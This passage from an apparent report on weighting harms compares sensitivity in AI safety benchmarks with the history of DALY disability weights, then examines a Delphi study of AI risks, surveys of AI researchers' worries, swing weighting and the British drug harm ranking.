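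*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* scored 13 open models' answers to the questions from five benchmarks, using all five benchmarks' scoring methods on each set of answers. Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate by 0.155 (measured as a standard deviation), compared with 0.099 for changing the questions, though the difference was borderline significant. The researchers excluded one scoring method from the rankings because it rated 97% of answers to its own benchmark's questions as unsafe. Even without it, a model trained for finance moved across nine places.

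For comparison, tripling a weight in SPQR reversed one pair in 55, and giving current harms half the total weight in the AI Safety Index reversed one in 12. These studies cover different models with different gaps between them, so they can't show that graders generally matter more than weights. But they suggest that moderately changing the weights can have about as much effect as rewording the grader's instructions.

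Repeating a test doesn't detect either problem. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) graded nine models on investment banking tasks, using weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 for criteria of increasing importance, and got the same ranking in all three runs. That shows the ranking is repeatable with those weights and that grader. If it had counted only the tasks where a model met every critical criterion, the best model would have scored 2% and the others 0% or 1%, which would barely have separated them.

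The effect of changing the weights also depends on the grader, so testing the two separately can mislead. In the study of grader instructions, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points on copyright requests, 4.3 points on chemical and biological weapons, and not at all on harassment. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the questions. If all the categories moved together, the overall rate could vary by up to 12.6 points, and copyright would account for about four-fifths of that. Giving each copyright request a tenth of the weight of any other request would reduce the maximum to 4.7 points.

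Severity weights could therefore make that ranking less dependent on the grader, because graders disagree most about a harm that many people would consider less severe. The benefit is limited, because the average harmful rate for chemical and biological requests was only 5.5%, and a swing of 4.3 points is large relative to that. If those requests were weighted heavily, the grader's wording could determine which of two models with similar rates ranks higher.

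## Disability weights: how health measurement set its severity weights and what was disputed

Sensitivity analysis can show how far a ranking depends on its weights, but someone still has to choose them. Health statisticians have faced that choice since 1993, when the World Bank introduced the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) (Abdi, Bashir and colleagues, 2026, *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*). The DALY puts diseases that kill a few people on the same scale as conditions that make millions slightly unwell. Comparing an AI model that fails rarely but severely with one that fails often but mildly is much the same problem.

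Most DALY figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates health losses for nearly every country. Its researchers published one set of weights in 1996 and a very different set in 2012, and critics have disputed both.

### How a weight can reorder two diseases

Von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2020), in *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, set out the calculation. In its simplest form, for one year:

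years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

years lived with disability = people with the condition × disability weight

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

A disability weight runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). "Disability" here means any loss of health, including a week of diarrhoea. One disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is roughly one lost year of healthy life, according to the overview *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*.

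Suppose an infection kills 1,000 people in a year, each of whom would have lived another 30 years, and a million other people have a mild skin complaint with a weight of 0.04. The infection causes 30,000 DALYs and the skin complaint 40,000, so the skin complaint ranks higher. If the weight were 0.02, the skin complaint would cause 20,000 DALYs and the infection would rank higher; the ranking switches at a weight of 0.03.

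*Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) compared 22 sets of weights and found that the values for similar mild conditions can differ by a factor of two or more. Few people could say, for example, whether a year with a rash is 2% or 4% worse than a year without one. The weights for some serious conditions also differed widely. Severe depression had a weight of 0.147 in an Estonian study and 0.83 in a Dutch one.

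### The person trade-off

A panel of 10 medical experts set the 1996 weights, which covered 483 consequences of disease and injury. They valued 22 "indicator conditions" directly, then placed the others by comparing them with those 22. According to Abdi and colleagues, most of the panel came from high-income countries.

The experts' main method was the person trade-off. Imagine having enough money to give one more year of life either to 1,000 healthy people or to *N* people with a certain condition. The larger *N* has to be before the two options seem equally good, the worse the condition is:

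disability weight = 1 − 1,000/*N*

If someone is indifferent at *N* = 2,500, a year with the condition is worth 0.4 of a healthy year, so the weight is 0.6. The World Health Organization's 2004 update of the study gave blindness this weight.

The method is poorly suited to mild conditions. A weight of 0.02 corresponds to an *N* of 1,020 and a weight of 0.04 to an *N* of 1,042. To rank the infection and the skin complaint, a panel member would have to judge whether 1,000 healthy people are equivalent to 1,020 people with the skin complaint or to 1,042.

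A second version of the question was about cures. Experts chose between a year of life for 1,000 healthy people and a year free of the condition for *M* people who have it. Someone who is indifferent at *M* = 5,000 values the cure a fifth as much as the year of life, which gives a weight of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. Each expert's answers to the two versions had to produce the same weight.

### Are disabled people's lives worth less?

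Many people would give answers that imply different weights. They might think extending a blind person's life is just as valuable as extending a sighted person's, which makes *N* equal to 1,000 and the weight zero. They might also think curing blindness is worth a lot, which makes the weight well above zero. These beliefs are consistent, but a single weight can't express both.

In *The value of DALY life*, Arnesen and Nord (1999) argued that the procedure's consistency requirement forced people to answer the first question in ways that violated their ethical beliefs and devalued disabled people's lives. Someone who values all lives equally could not have met the requirement by changing only the answer about cures, because no finite *M* on that question gives a weight of zero.

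Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and four colleagues, who coordinated a European project on disability weights, replied that the weights measure how severe a condition is and don't presuppose that disabled people's lives are worth less. They argued that if every condition had a weight of zero, preventing or curing a disability would count for nothing, which would really discriminate against disabled people. But they agreed with Arnesen and Nord that the two versions are different questions and needn't produce the same value.

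The reply is right about ranking diseases, but the objection is right about deciding whose life to extend, where the same weight can be discriminatory. Years of life lost depend only on age at death, so in a disease ranking the death of a blind 40-year-old counts as much as the death of a sighted one. But extending a blind person's life by a year removes one year of life lost and adds 0.6 of a year lived with disability, for a net gain of only 0.4 of a DALY.

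There was little evidence about how the experts themselves felt. Arnesen and Nord had surveyed 11 fellow participants after a training workshop in Rotterdam. Essink-Bot and colleagues complained that the workshop had 20 participants and that nobody had asked them. Arnesen and Nord answered that they had left out the organisers, who could hardly judge what it was like to be put through the procedure. A survey of 11 people can't settle much. The dispute about the procedure itself didn't last. Arnesen and Nord wrote that by May 1999 the DALY's developers had proposed a different approach.

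### Asking the public who is healthier

For the 2010 edition of the study, Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed more than 30,000 members of the public instead of the panel, and asked them a much easier question than the trade-off (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Each respondent read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier. The descriptions used everyday words and mostly left out the disease's name.

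Interviewers questioned 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people from 167 countries answered a web survey. Each household respondent compared 15 random pairs of conditions, drawn from 108 that were easy to describe and could last a lifetime. The web survey covered all 220 conditions. Together the surveys produced 379,492 comparisons.

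None of these answers contains a number, so the researchers used a statistical model (probit regression) to infer distances from how often people disagreed:

probability that people call A healthier than B = Φ(severity of B − severity of A)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people split 50–50 on which of two conditions is healthier, the conditions are equally severe. If 84% call A healthier, B is one unit more severe, and if 98% do, B is about two units more severe. The model fits all the pairs together, so it can estimate the distance between two conditions that nobody compared directly.

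How much people disagree about which of two conditions is worse is an imperfect measure of how much the conditions differ in severity. Nearly everyone would say that a person missing one finger is healthier than a person missing two. Taken alone, that agreement implies a large difference in severity, though the real difference is small. Comparisons with other conditions reduce this error because people would judge either injury healthier than, for example, severe back pain about equally often.

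The model's units have no connection to death, so the researchers needed a second question to convert them to the scale from 0 to 1. They asked some respondents whether a health programme that prevented deaths did more good than one that prevented a larger number of non-fatal illnesses. If people are evenly split between preventing 1,000 rapid deaths and preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong illness, the illness has a weight of 0.2.

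This question is close to the second version of the person trade-off, but it asks about health benefits rather than how to spend money. It appeared only in the web survey and covered only 30 conditions. The web respondents were volunteers, and 93% had higher education. So although villagers in Bangladesh helped rank the conditions, they had no say in how any of them compared with death.

### Weights that changed

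The old and new weights had a correlation of 0.70 across the 126 conditions that appeared in both sets, at least in similar form. Salomon and colleagues single out several with large changes:

| Condition | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Amputated fingers | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |

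One year of blindness counted as much as 10 years of acute low back pain in the old set, but counts as much as less than one year of it in the new set. Six of the 10 pairs of conditions in the table change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.2. The table shows some of the most extreme changes, so the order of the full list changed much less.

These changes alter the estimated benefits of treatments. Preventing 30 years of blindness averted 18 DALYs under the old weight and about 6 under the new one. Abdi and colleagues describe a study of hospital treatments in India in which the choice of weights substantially changed the treatments' estimated benefits and therefore their cost-effectiveness rankings.

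The weight for blindness fell between the two studies without any new finding that blindness was less bad than doctors had thought. Both the respondents and the question had changed. Salomon and colleagues deliberately measured loss of health rather than loss of welfare (the total effect on a person's life), and they suggest that this may partly explain the lower weight.

Erik Nord, who co-wrote the 1999 objection, and later Kristin Voigt and Nicholas King questioned what the word "healthier" measures. A blind person can be fit, free of pain and never ill. If asked whether that person is healthier than a person with a bad back, a respondent might reasonably say yes, and still much prefer having the bad back to being blind. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) acknowledges that the question may produce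 biased answers when people don't think of having a condition as being ill, and gives this as a possible reason why back pain received a higher weight than profound intellectual disability.

The case for measuring health alone is that welfare depends on circumstances. Salomon and colleagues point out that the same injury may reduce welfare less in a country with disability insurance than in one without it. A weight that measures only health loss can be the same everywhere, which is convenient for global statistics. But it leaves out much of what makes blindness bad for people, such as lost work or dependence on others.

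The wording of the descriptions had an equally large effect. The 2010 description of complete deafness didn't mention difficulty communicating or relating to other people, and the description of a treated spinal injury didn't mention incontinence. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added these details and surveyed people again:

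| Condition | First description | Revised description |
|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.047 | 0.296 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, treated | 0.369 | 0.589 |

The first two weights became more than six times as large. Both descriptions of deafness were accurate, and a respondent who had never met a deaf person had little other information to judge by. In contrast, telling people that both conditions in a pair would last a week rather than a lifetime made almost no difference to which person they called healthier.

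### Do people in different countries agree?

In their 2012 paper, Salomon and colleagues claim that people from very different cultures judge health in much the same way. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results from all the surveys, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. They call this strong evidence against the popular view that such judgements vary widely between cultures.

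Disability weight surveys give good evidence that people broadly agree on how to rank health conditions by severity. Results from highly educated web volunteers and from respondents on the Tanzanian island of Pemba, 35% of whom had no formal schooling, had a correlation of 0.89. Comparing two surveys directly is a better test than comparing each survey with the combined data, which include that survey's own answers.

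But countries can agree on the order and relative spacing of conditions and still disagree on their weights. If people in one country thought every condition was twice as bad relative to death as people in another did, the correlation could still be perfect. In the earlier example, the infection would rank first in one country and the skin complaint in the other. Salomon and colleagues say they can't tell whether different countries make similar trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal conditions.

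The European study repeated the web survey with 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. It fixed the main weakness of the original by matching its samples to each country's population aged 18 to 65 on age, sex and education. Of 172 conditions described identically in both studies, 141 (82%) had a European weight inside the 95% uncertainty interval of the 2010 weight.

But those intervals are wide. The 2010 interval for metastatic cancer runs from 0.33 to 0.64, so its upper end is nearly twice its lower end. Haagsma and colleagues also converted their results to the 0-to-1 scale by fitting them to the 2010 weights, which forces the two sets to have similar overall levels. They note that their study contains no new information about trade-offs with death.

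Haagsma and colleagues tried to collect that information by asking respondents to choose between preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing between 1,500 and 10,000 cases of a lifelong illness. Raising the number of cases from 1,500 to 10,000 should have led many more people to choose the illness programme, but the share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. The severity of the illness also made less difference than expected. They concluded that many people were probably answering at random and that the question may not be suitable for web surveys of the general public.

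The 2013 weights still use the 2010 volunteers' answers to determine how every condition compares with death, even though the number of respondents doubled to about 61,000. The larger sample makes the order of the conditions more reliable, but it does not improve the comparison with death, which determines whether a common mild condition outranks a rare fatal one.

In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) surveyed another 3,994 people. Their weights had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the European ones, but 76 of 140 (54%) fell outside the European uncertainty intervals. They conclude that Dutch preferences differ from those of other European countries.

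This result seems to contradict the European one partly because the intervals differ in width. The Dutch weight for metastatic cancer, 0.473, falls outside the European interval of 0.317 to 0.417 but well inside the 2010 interval, which is three times as wide. Counting how many weights fall inside an interval can therefore make the same disagreement look small or large. For ranking diseases, the number of pairs that change order would be more useful.

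### The survey in Cape Town

The clearest disagreement with the global weights comes from Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 677 people there about 51 conditions, conducted with the same descriptions and software as the 2010 study. The resulting weights had a correlation of only about 0.66 with the global ones (R² = 0.44).

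Respondents seemed to care more about physical mobility than about mental functioning:

| Condition | 2010 weight | Lavender Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated forearm fracture, long term | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Loss of one leg, untreated | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Severe depression | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Severe depression counts four times as much as losing a leg and going untreated in the global set, but in Lavender Hill the lost leg counts about one and a half times as much as the depression. One possible reason is that 59% of households there had an income of about $228 a month or less, and a manual worker whose arm never heals can lose their living. If so, respondents were judging welfare even though the interviewers had asked about health.

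Some of the differences must be noise, though. Moderate vision impairment got a higher weight than blindness, and ear pain got the fifth-highest weight. The 677 people made 15 comparisons each, which gave only about eight answers for each possible pair.

Neethling and colleagues also asked each person how many years of life they would give up to avoid one of 10 conditions. The answers correlated negatively with the paired comparisons. A treated spinal injury at the neck was the worst of the 10 by this method, with a weight of 0.70, but its weight in the paired comparisons was 0.31. The loss of a leg had a weight of 0.05 by the years-of-life method and 0.50 in the paired comparisons. The researchers discarded the years-of-life answers and, like the European team, fitted their scale to the 2010 weights. Because the two methods gave nearly opposite orders, it is hard to know which one describes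 what people in Lavender Hill care about.

Earlier studies also found disagreement between countries and between groups within them. Neethling and colleagues cite a study in which 241 health professionals, policy makers, disabled people and carers in 14 countries ranked 17 conditions. The ranks of 13 conditions differed significantly between countries. In Zimbabwe, health professionals ranked 22 conditions much as the 1996 panel had, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between their ranking and the local public's was only about a third. This suggests that health professionals in different countries may agree with one another more than with the public in their own country.

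These studies provide evidence that people agree on which conditions are clearly worse than others, at least when they have similar education and incomes. They provide much less support for giving a condition the same exact weight everywhere.

### Age weights, discounting and life expectancy

DALYs originally also weighted years of life by age and by how far in the future they fell. Years in childhood and old age counted less than years in between, with a year at age 25 counting about twice as much as a year at age 5 or 70. Future years lost value at a rate of 3% a year. *Can the value choices in DALYs influence global priority-setting?* points out that these choices, together with disability weights, made the value of a year of life depend on a person's age and health.

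Discounting alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose one disease kills 1,000 newborns, who each lose 80 years, and another kills 2,000 adults, who each lose 30 years.

| | Without discounting | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 newborns | 80,000 years | about 30,300 years |
| 2,000 adults | 60,000 years | about 39,600 years |

Without discounting, the newborns' disease is worse than the adults' disease. Discounting reverses that order. It reduces the loss from each newborn's death by more than 60%, because most of the lost years are far in the future.

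The 2010 study dropped age weights and discounting, so a healthy year now counts the same at any age and at any time. This removed two disputed numbers, but equal weights are also a value judgement. Someone who thinks a young parent's death is worse than a newborn's, because other people depend on the parent, can no longer include that belief in the calculation.

The choice of life expectancy is similar but less obvious. Von der Lippe and colleagues describe three options. Australia, New Zealand and Turkey compare each death with an ideal life expectancy that is the same for everyone. Scotland, Austria and Estonia use their own populations' life expectancy, which is shorter, so fatal diseases count for less relative to non-fatal ones. An older method counts only the years lost before a fixed age such as 75, which implicitly gives every death after that age a weight of zero.

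### Using disability weights for AI harms

Some AI harms are health problems, and for those the DALY can provide severity weights directly. A disability weight measures the loss per year, so the severity weight for one instance of a harm also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that bad medical advice from a chatbot has one of the following results. The weights are from the 2010 set and the durations are assumptions:

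| Result | Disability weight | Duration | DALYs | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe diarrhoea | 0.281 | 1 week | 0.0054 | 1 |
| Severe depression | 0.655 | 6 months | 0.33 | 61 |
| Blindness | 0.195 | 40 years | 7.8 | about 1,450 |
| Death | 1 | 40 years | 40 | about 7,400 |

The disability weight for death is less than four times the weight for severe diarrhoea. Almost all of the 7,400-fold difference in total health loss between them comes from duration, so a benchmark that grades only how bad a harm is while it lasts would leave out most of that difference.

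Model A from the first section is safer than model B if a severe harm has more than 50 times the weight of a minor harm. If a minor harm is a week of severe diarrhoea and a severe harm is a death, A is clearly safer. If a severe harm is instead six months of severe depression, A is still safer, but the published uncertainty interval for that condition gives severity weights from about 44 to 76, so the ranking is uncertain. The Estonian disability weight for severe depression would give a severity weight of about 14, which would make B safer.

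Many other AI harms have no disability weight. Being defrauded, losing a job to a biased hiring system or having private messages exposed can seriously harm someone without making them ill. Any weight for these harms has to measure welfare rather than health, and Salomon and colleagues expected judgements about welfare to vary more between societies than judgements about health. Their evidence of cross-cultural agreement about health therefore doesn't show that people would agree about fraud or privacy.

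The comparison is weakest for catastrophes. A disability weight can't exceed 1, because the scale treats death as the worst possible outcome for a person. This is a convention even within health economics. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a related measure for evaluating treatments, allows states worse than death and counts keeping someone alive in such a state as a loss. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects that these values come from the general public, while people who live in such states usually consider their lives well worth living.

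DALYs increase with the number of victims. A pandemic that kills 30 million people who each lose 40 years of life amounts to 1.2 billion DALYs. But this total only adds up individual deaths and leaves out lasting damage to society. DALYs also can't measure the harm of humans losing control over AI systems before anyone has become ill as a result.

Paired comparison wouldn't show how much worse a pandemic is than a wrong train time. If every respondent says the pandemic is worse, researchers can't use disagreement between respondents to estimate the size of the gap, only infer that it is very large. They could add harms of intermediate severity between the two, but the errors at each step would multiply. If each of six steps is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the final weight is wrong by a factor of 64. Asking people to make direct trade-offs looks no more promising, since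 respondents in the European survey barely distinguished 1,500 cases of an illness from 10,000.

Health researchers could also find mistakes in their weights, because many people have lived with the conditions or treated patients who have them. When the first weights for deafness and spinal injury were surprisingly low, critics could point to what the descriptions had left out, and a new survey corrected the weights. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so a description of one could leave out something equally important without anyone noticing.

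## Weights from experts

Researchers often ask experts to compare very different harms. A medical panel set the first disability weights, and Wu and colleagues had doctors rate the actions in their medical benchmark. Experts can estimate how likely a harm is and judge how bad it would be compared with other harms, but later events can test only the likelihood estimates. In a large 2026 study of AI risks, experts mainly estimated likelihoods, and the organisers chose the severity weights. A British panel that ranked drugs by harm chose its own weights, and the dispute over its ranking included most of the objections that an expert-weighted AI ranking would face.

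### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The Delphi method collects judgements from a group without a meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately and gives reasons. The organisers share these anonymously with the group, the experts can revise their answers, and the process repeats for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Exchanging reasons also removes disagreements that arise only because two people read a definition differently. But experts who see the group's answers may move towards the middle without being persuaded by the reasons, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the group is right.

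For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The team, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Between rounds, they saw charts of one another's ratings, written comments, and AI-generated summaries of those comments.

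The study covered 24 risks, ranging from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points over five severity levels to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. The researchers defined every level for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Score | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
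| Minor | 2 | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 3 | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | 4 | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | 5 | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. In the first scenario, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2030. In the second, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

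These probabilities are very high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they didn't ask about the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. They also describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. If the experts overestimated every probability of catastrophe by the same factor, the ranking of risks by that probability would still be right. But a score that adds catastrophes to everyday harms would be wrong, because the weight on catastrophe would multiply the overestimate.

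### Averaging the five levels

The researchers gave each risk one severity score by averaging the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), which average to 2.55.

Negligible harm already scores 1, so a more severe level adds only the difference between its score and 1. Minor harm adds 1 point and catastrophe adds 4. In the example, the 30% chance of minor harm therefore adds 0.3 to the score, and the 5% chance of catastrophe adds only 0.2. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, with at most 99 casualties, scores 3, the same as a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of killing more than a million people.

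The experts supplied the probabilities. The severity levels are numbered 1 to 5, which makes a catastrophe count as only twice as bad as substantial harm, a ratio the experts never stated.

The numbering affects the top of the ranking. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. Its last column gives the average when catastrophe is scored as 10 instead of 5.

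| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) | Average if catastrophe scores 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 4.57 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 4.54 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 4.32 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 4.37 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 4.08 |

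"Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. It ties for first place despite having a lower probability of catastrophe than the other two leaders, so its remaining probability must be at more severe levels than theirs. If catastrophe is scored above 5 and the other scores stay the same, competitive dynamics falls to third. At a score of about 6.4, power centralisation overtakes it too, and it falls to fourth of the five.

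Weights based on deaths would far exceed 6.4. Suppose substantial harm means 10 deaths, severe harm 10,000 and catastrophe 1 million, the minimum for that level. The expected deaths from catastrophe are then 166,000 for competitive dynamics and 180,000 for power centralisation. Severe harm could add at most about 8,300 deaths to the total for competitive dynamics, even if the experts had put all their remaining probability there, so it ranks fourth of the five however they distributed the rest.

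All five intervals for the probability of catastrophe include 17%. If we treat the groups of experts who rated each risk as independent, the gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is about 1.4 standard errors, so a new sample of experts could easily reverse it. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is more likely to persist.

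The order also depends on which of the two scenarios is used. With pragmatic mitigations, the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to 7%, lower than for at least six other risks. Three of those six (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and AI misalignment) aren't in the top five by average severity under business as usual.

The apparent benefit of mitigation also depends on the weights. For dangerous capabilities, mitigation lowers the average score by at most 0.53 points, about a fifth of the way down to negligible, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 21.5% to 12%, a reduction of more than two-fifths. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophes would therefore consider mitigation about twice as effective as someone who goes by the average score.

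MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, the study's interactive site, sorts the risks by probability of catastrophe unless the visitor switches to average severity. Using the same answers, sorting by probability gives every harm below catastrophe a weight of zero, while averaging gives catastrophe a weight only a third larger than that of severe harm.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Ranking by the probability of catastrophe avoids the 1-to-5 scores, but it still treats all catastrophes as equal. The top level starts at a million deaths and includes threats to all of humanity, so one outcome in it could kill 8,000 times as many people as another. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions for different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally severe. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian world government might belong with 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

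The levels don't equate money and deaths consistently either. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death, while the substantial level starts at one casualty or $1 million. Two experts could therefore put the same event in different levels if one thinks mainly about money and the other mainly about lives.

The researchers originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after six experts tried out the survey, because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change was sensible, but it left a loss of $50 billion between two levels. The headline result also depends heavily on the threshold. At $10 billion, experts would presumably have considered catastrophe much more likely for several risks, without expecting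 any more harm.

Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression but don't claim to have an answer. They propose a separate Delphi study to agree on the severity scale. Such a study could ask experts directly for severity weights, though members of the public struggled with similar questions in the European disability survey.

### Different experts and different questions

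Experts in the Delphi study rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34, for environmental harm, to 163. A comparison of two risks is therefore partly a comparison of the people who rated them. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, and some do so more than others, those differences will affect the ranking.

One question avoided this problem by asking everyone to choose, from the 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Competitive dynamics, joint first by average severity, wasn't in the top five. Overreliance on AI came 8th by concern but 20th by severity.

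Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations for such differences: risks outside people's field may come to mind more easily, or people may care about harms that the severity levels don't fully capture. The second explanation fits overreliance well. The definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but none of the ten kinds of harm covers mental health or relationships. No category suited AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be harmed. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights category, found that the experts struggled to do so, and warned readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant.

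*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London, found different priorities among a broader group. The team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3.4%.

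Power concentration had 3.9% in the London survey, compared with 23.5% for power centralisation in the Delphi study. The Delphi experts could choose three risks, but a third of 23.5% is still about twice the London figure. Hype had 5.1% in the London survey, more than existential risk, and isn't among the Delphi study's 24 risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative risks. The figure is good evidence that most AI researchers in 2024 didn't name extinction as their main worry, but weak evidence about severity weights, because a person's greatest worry depends on probability as well as severity. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible might well answer "misinformation", even if they think extinction would be a billion times worse than a false news story.

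The percentage also depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. They counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Merging all five could give as much as 12%, more than any single category in the survey. But if malicious use were also merged with misuse, the two could give about 20%, and existential risk still wouldn't come first.

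The two studies used different questions and were more than a year apart, so the contrast between them doesn't isolate the effect of choosing different experts. Comparing groups within the London survey is better evidence. Respondents said whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Of those who thought it was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who thought it wasn't. At these rates, a panel drawn from the two groups would rank existential risk above hype only if more than three-quarters of its members thought AGI was inevitable. In the survey, about two-thirds of those with a firm view thought so.

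Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%), and researchers in companies were more likely than researchers elsewhere to name hype. Whoever recruits a panel therefore influences its priorities.

### Swing weighting

Neither survey asked experts to trade one harm against another. In swing weighting, experts do this by comparing how much it matters to go from the best result to the worst on each harm. The best and worst results come from the options being compared.

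Suppose the models in a comparison have between 0 and 200 insult failures and between 0 and 20 self-harm failures. If an expert considers the two swings equally important, 20 self-harm failures are as bad as 200 insults, so one self-harm failure has 10 times the severity weight of one insult. In general,

severity weight of one failure = swing weight ÷ number of failures in the swing

The method is useful because a statement such as "self-harm is twice as important as insults" is ambiguous. It could mean that one self-harm failure matters twice as much as one insult, or that all the self-harm failures in a test together matter twice as much as all the insults. In this example, a self-harm failure has a weight of 2 under the first reading and 20 under the second.

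Swing weights apply only to the options the experts considered. If someone adds a model with 100 self-harm failures, the self-harm swing becomes five times as large, and its weight should rise fivefold. An evaluator who keeps the old weights and rescales the scores to the new range would treat a self-harm failure as equal to 2 insults instead of 10, even though nobody's view of self-harm has changed.

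### The British drug ranking

David Nutt and other British drug researchers used swing weighting in one of the best-known harm rankings. Critics had objected to an earlier ranking by Nutt and others, from 2007, because it averaged nine harms without weighting them.

For the new ranking in *Drug harms in the UK*, Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) held a one-day workshop where a panel of drug experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. The government's advisory council on drugs had chosen the criteria a year earlier. Nine are harms to users, such as death, dependence and losing a job, and seven are harms to others, such as injury, crime and cost to the economy. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100 and no harm scored 0. A drug half as harmful as the worst one was meant to score 50, so the ratios between scores are meaningful, unlike those between severity levels. Panel members discussed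 their scores openly, unlike in a Delphi study, and often changed them.

To set the weights, the panel considered how large the difference was between no harm and the worst drug on each criterion, and how much that difference mattered to them. They gave the most important difference in each group of related criteria a weight of 100 and weighted the others relative to it. For example, deaths from causes such as accidents, lung cancer and HIV got 100, and deaths from the drug's own toxicity got 80. The panel then compared the top criteria across groups, and a computer rescaled all 16 weights to add up to 100.

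Economic cost received the largest weight, 12.8, followed by injuries to others at 11.5. The two kinds of death received 6.4 and 5.1. The swing for economic cost covers the worst drug's cost to the whole country, while the scale for toxicity compares a lethal dose with a normal one and doesn't account for how many people use the drug. The weights therefore don't mean that the panel cared more about money than lives.

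Alcohol came first by a wide margin:

| Drug | Harm to users (maximum 46) | Harm to others (maximum 54) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
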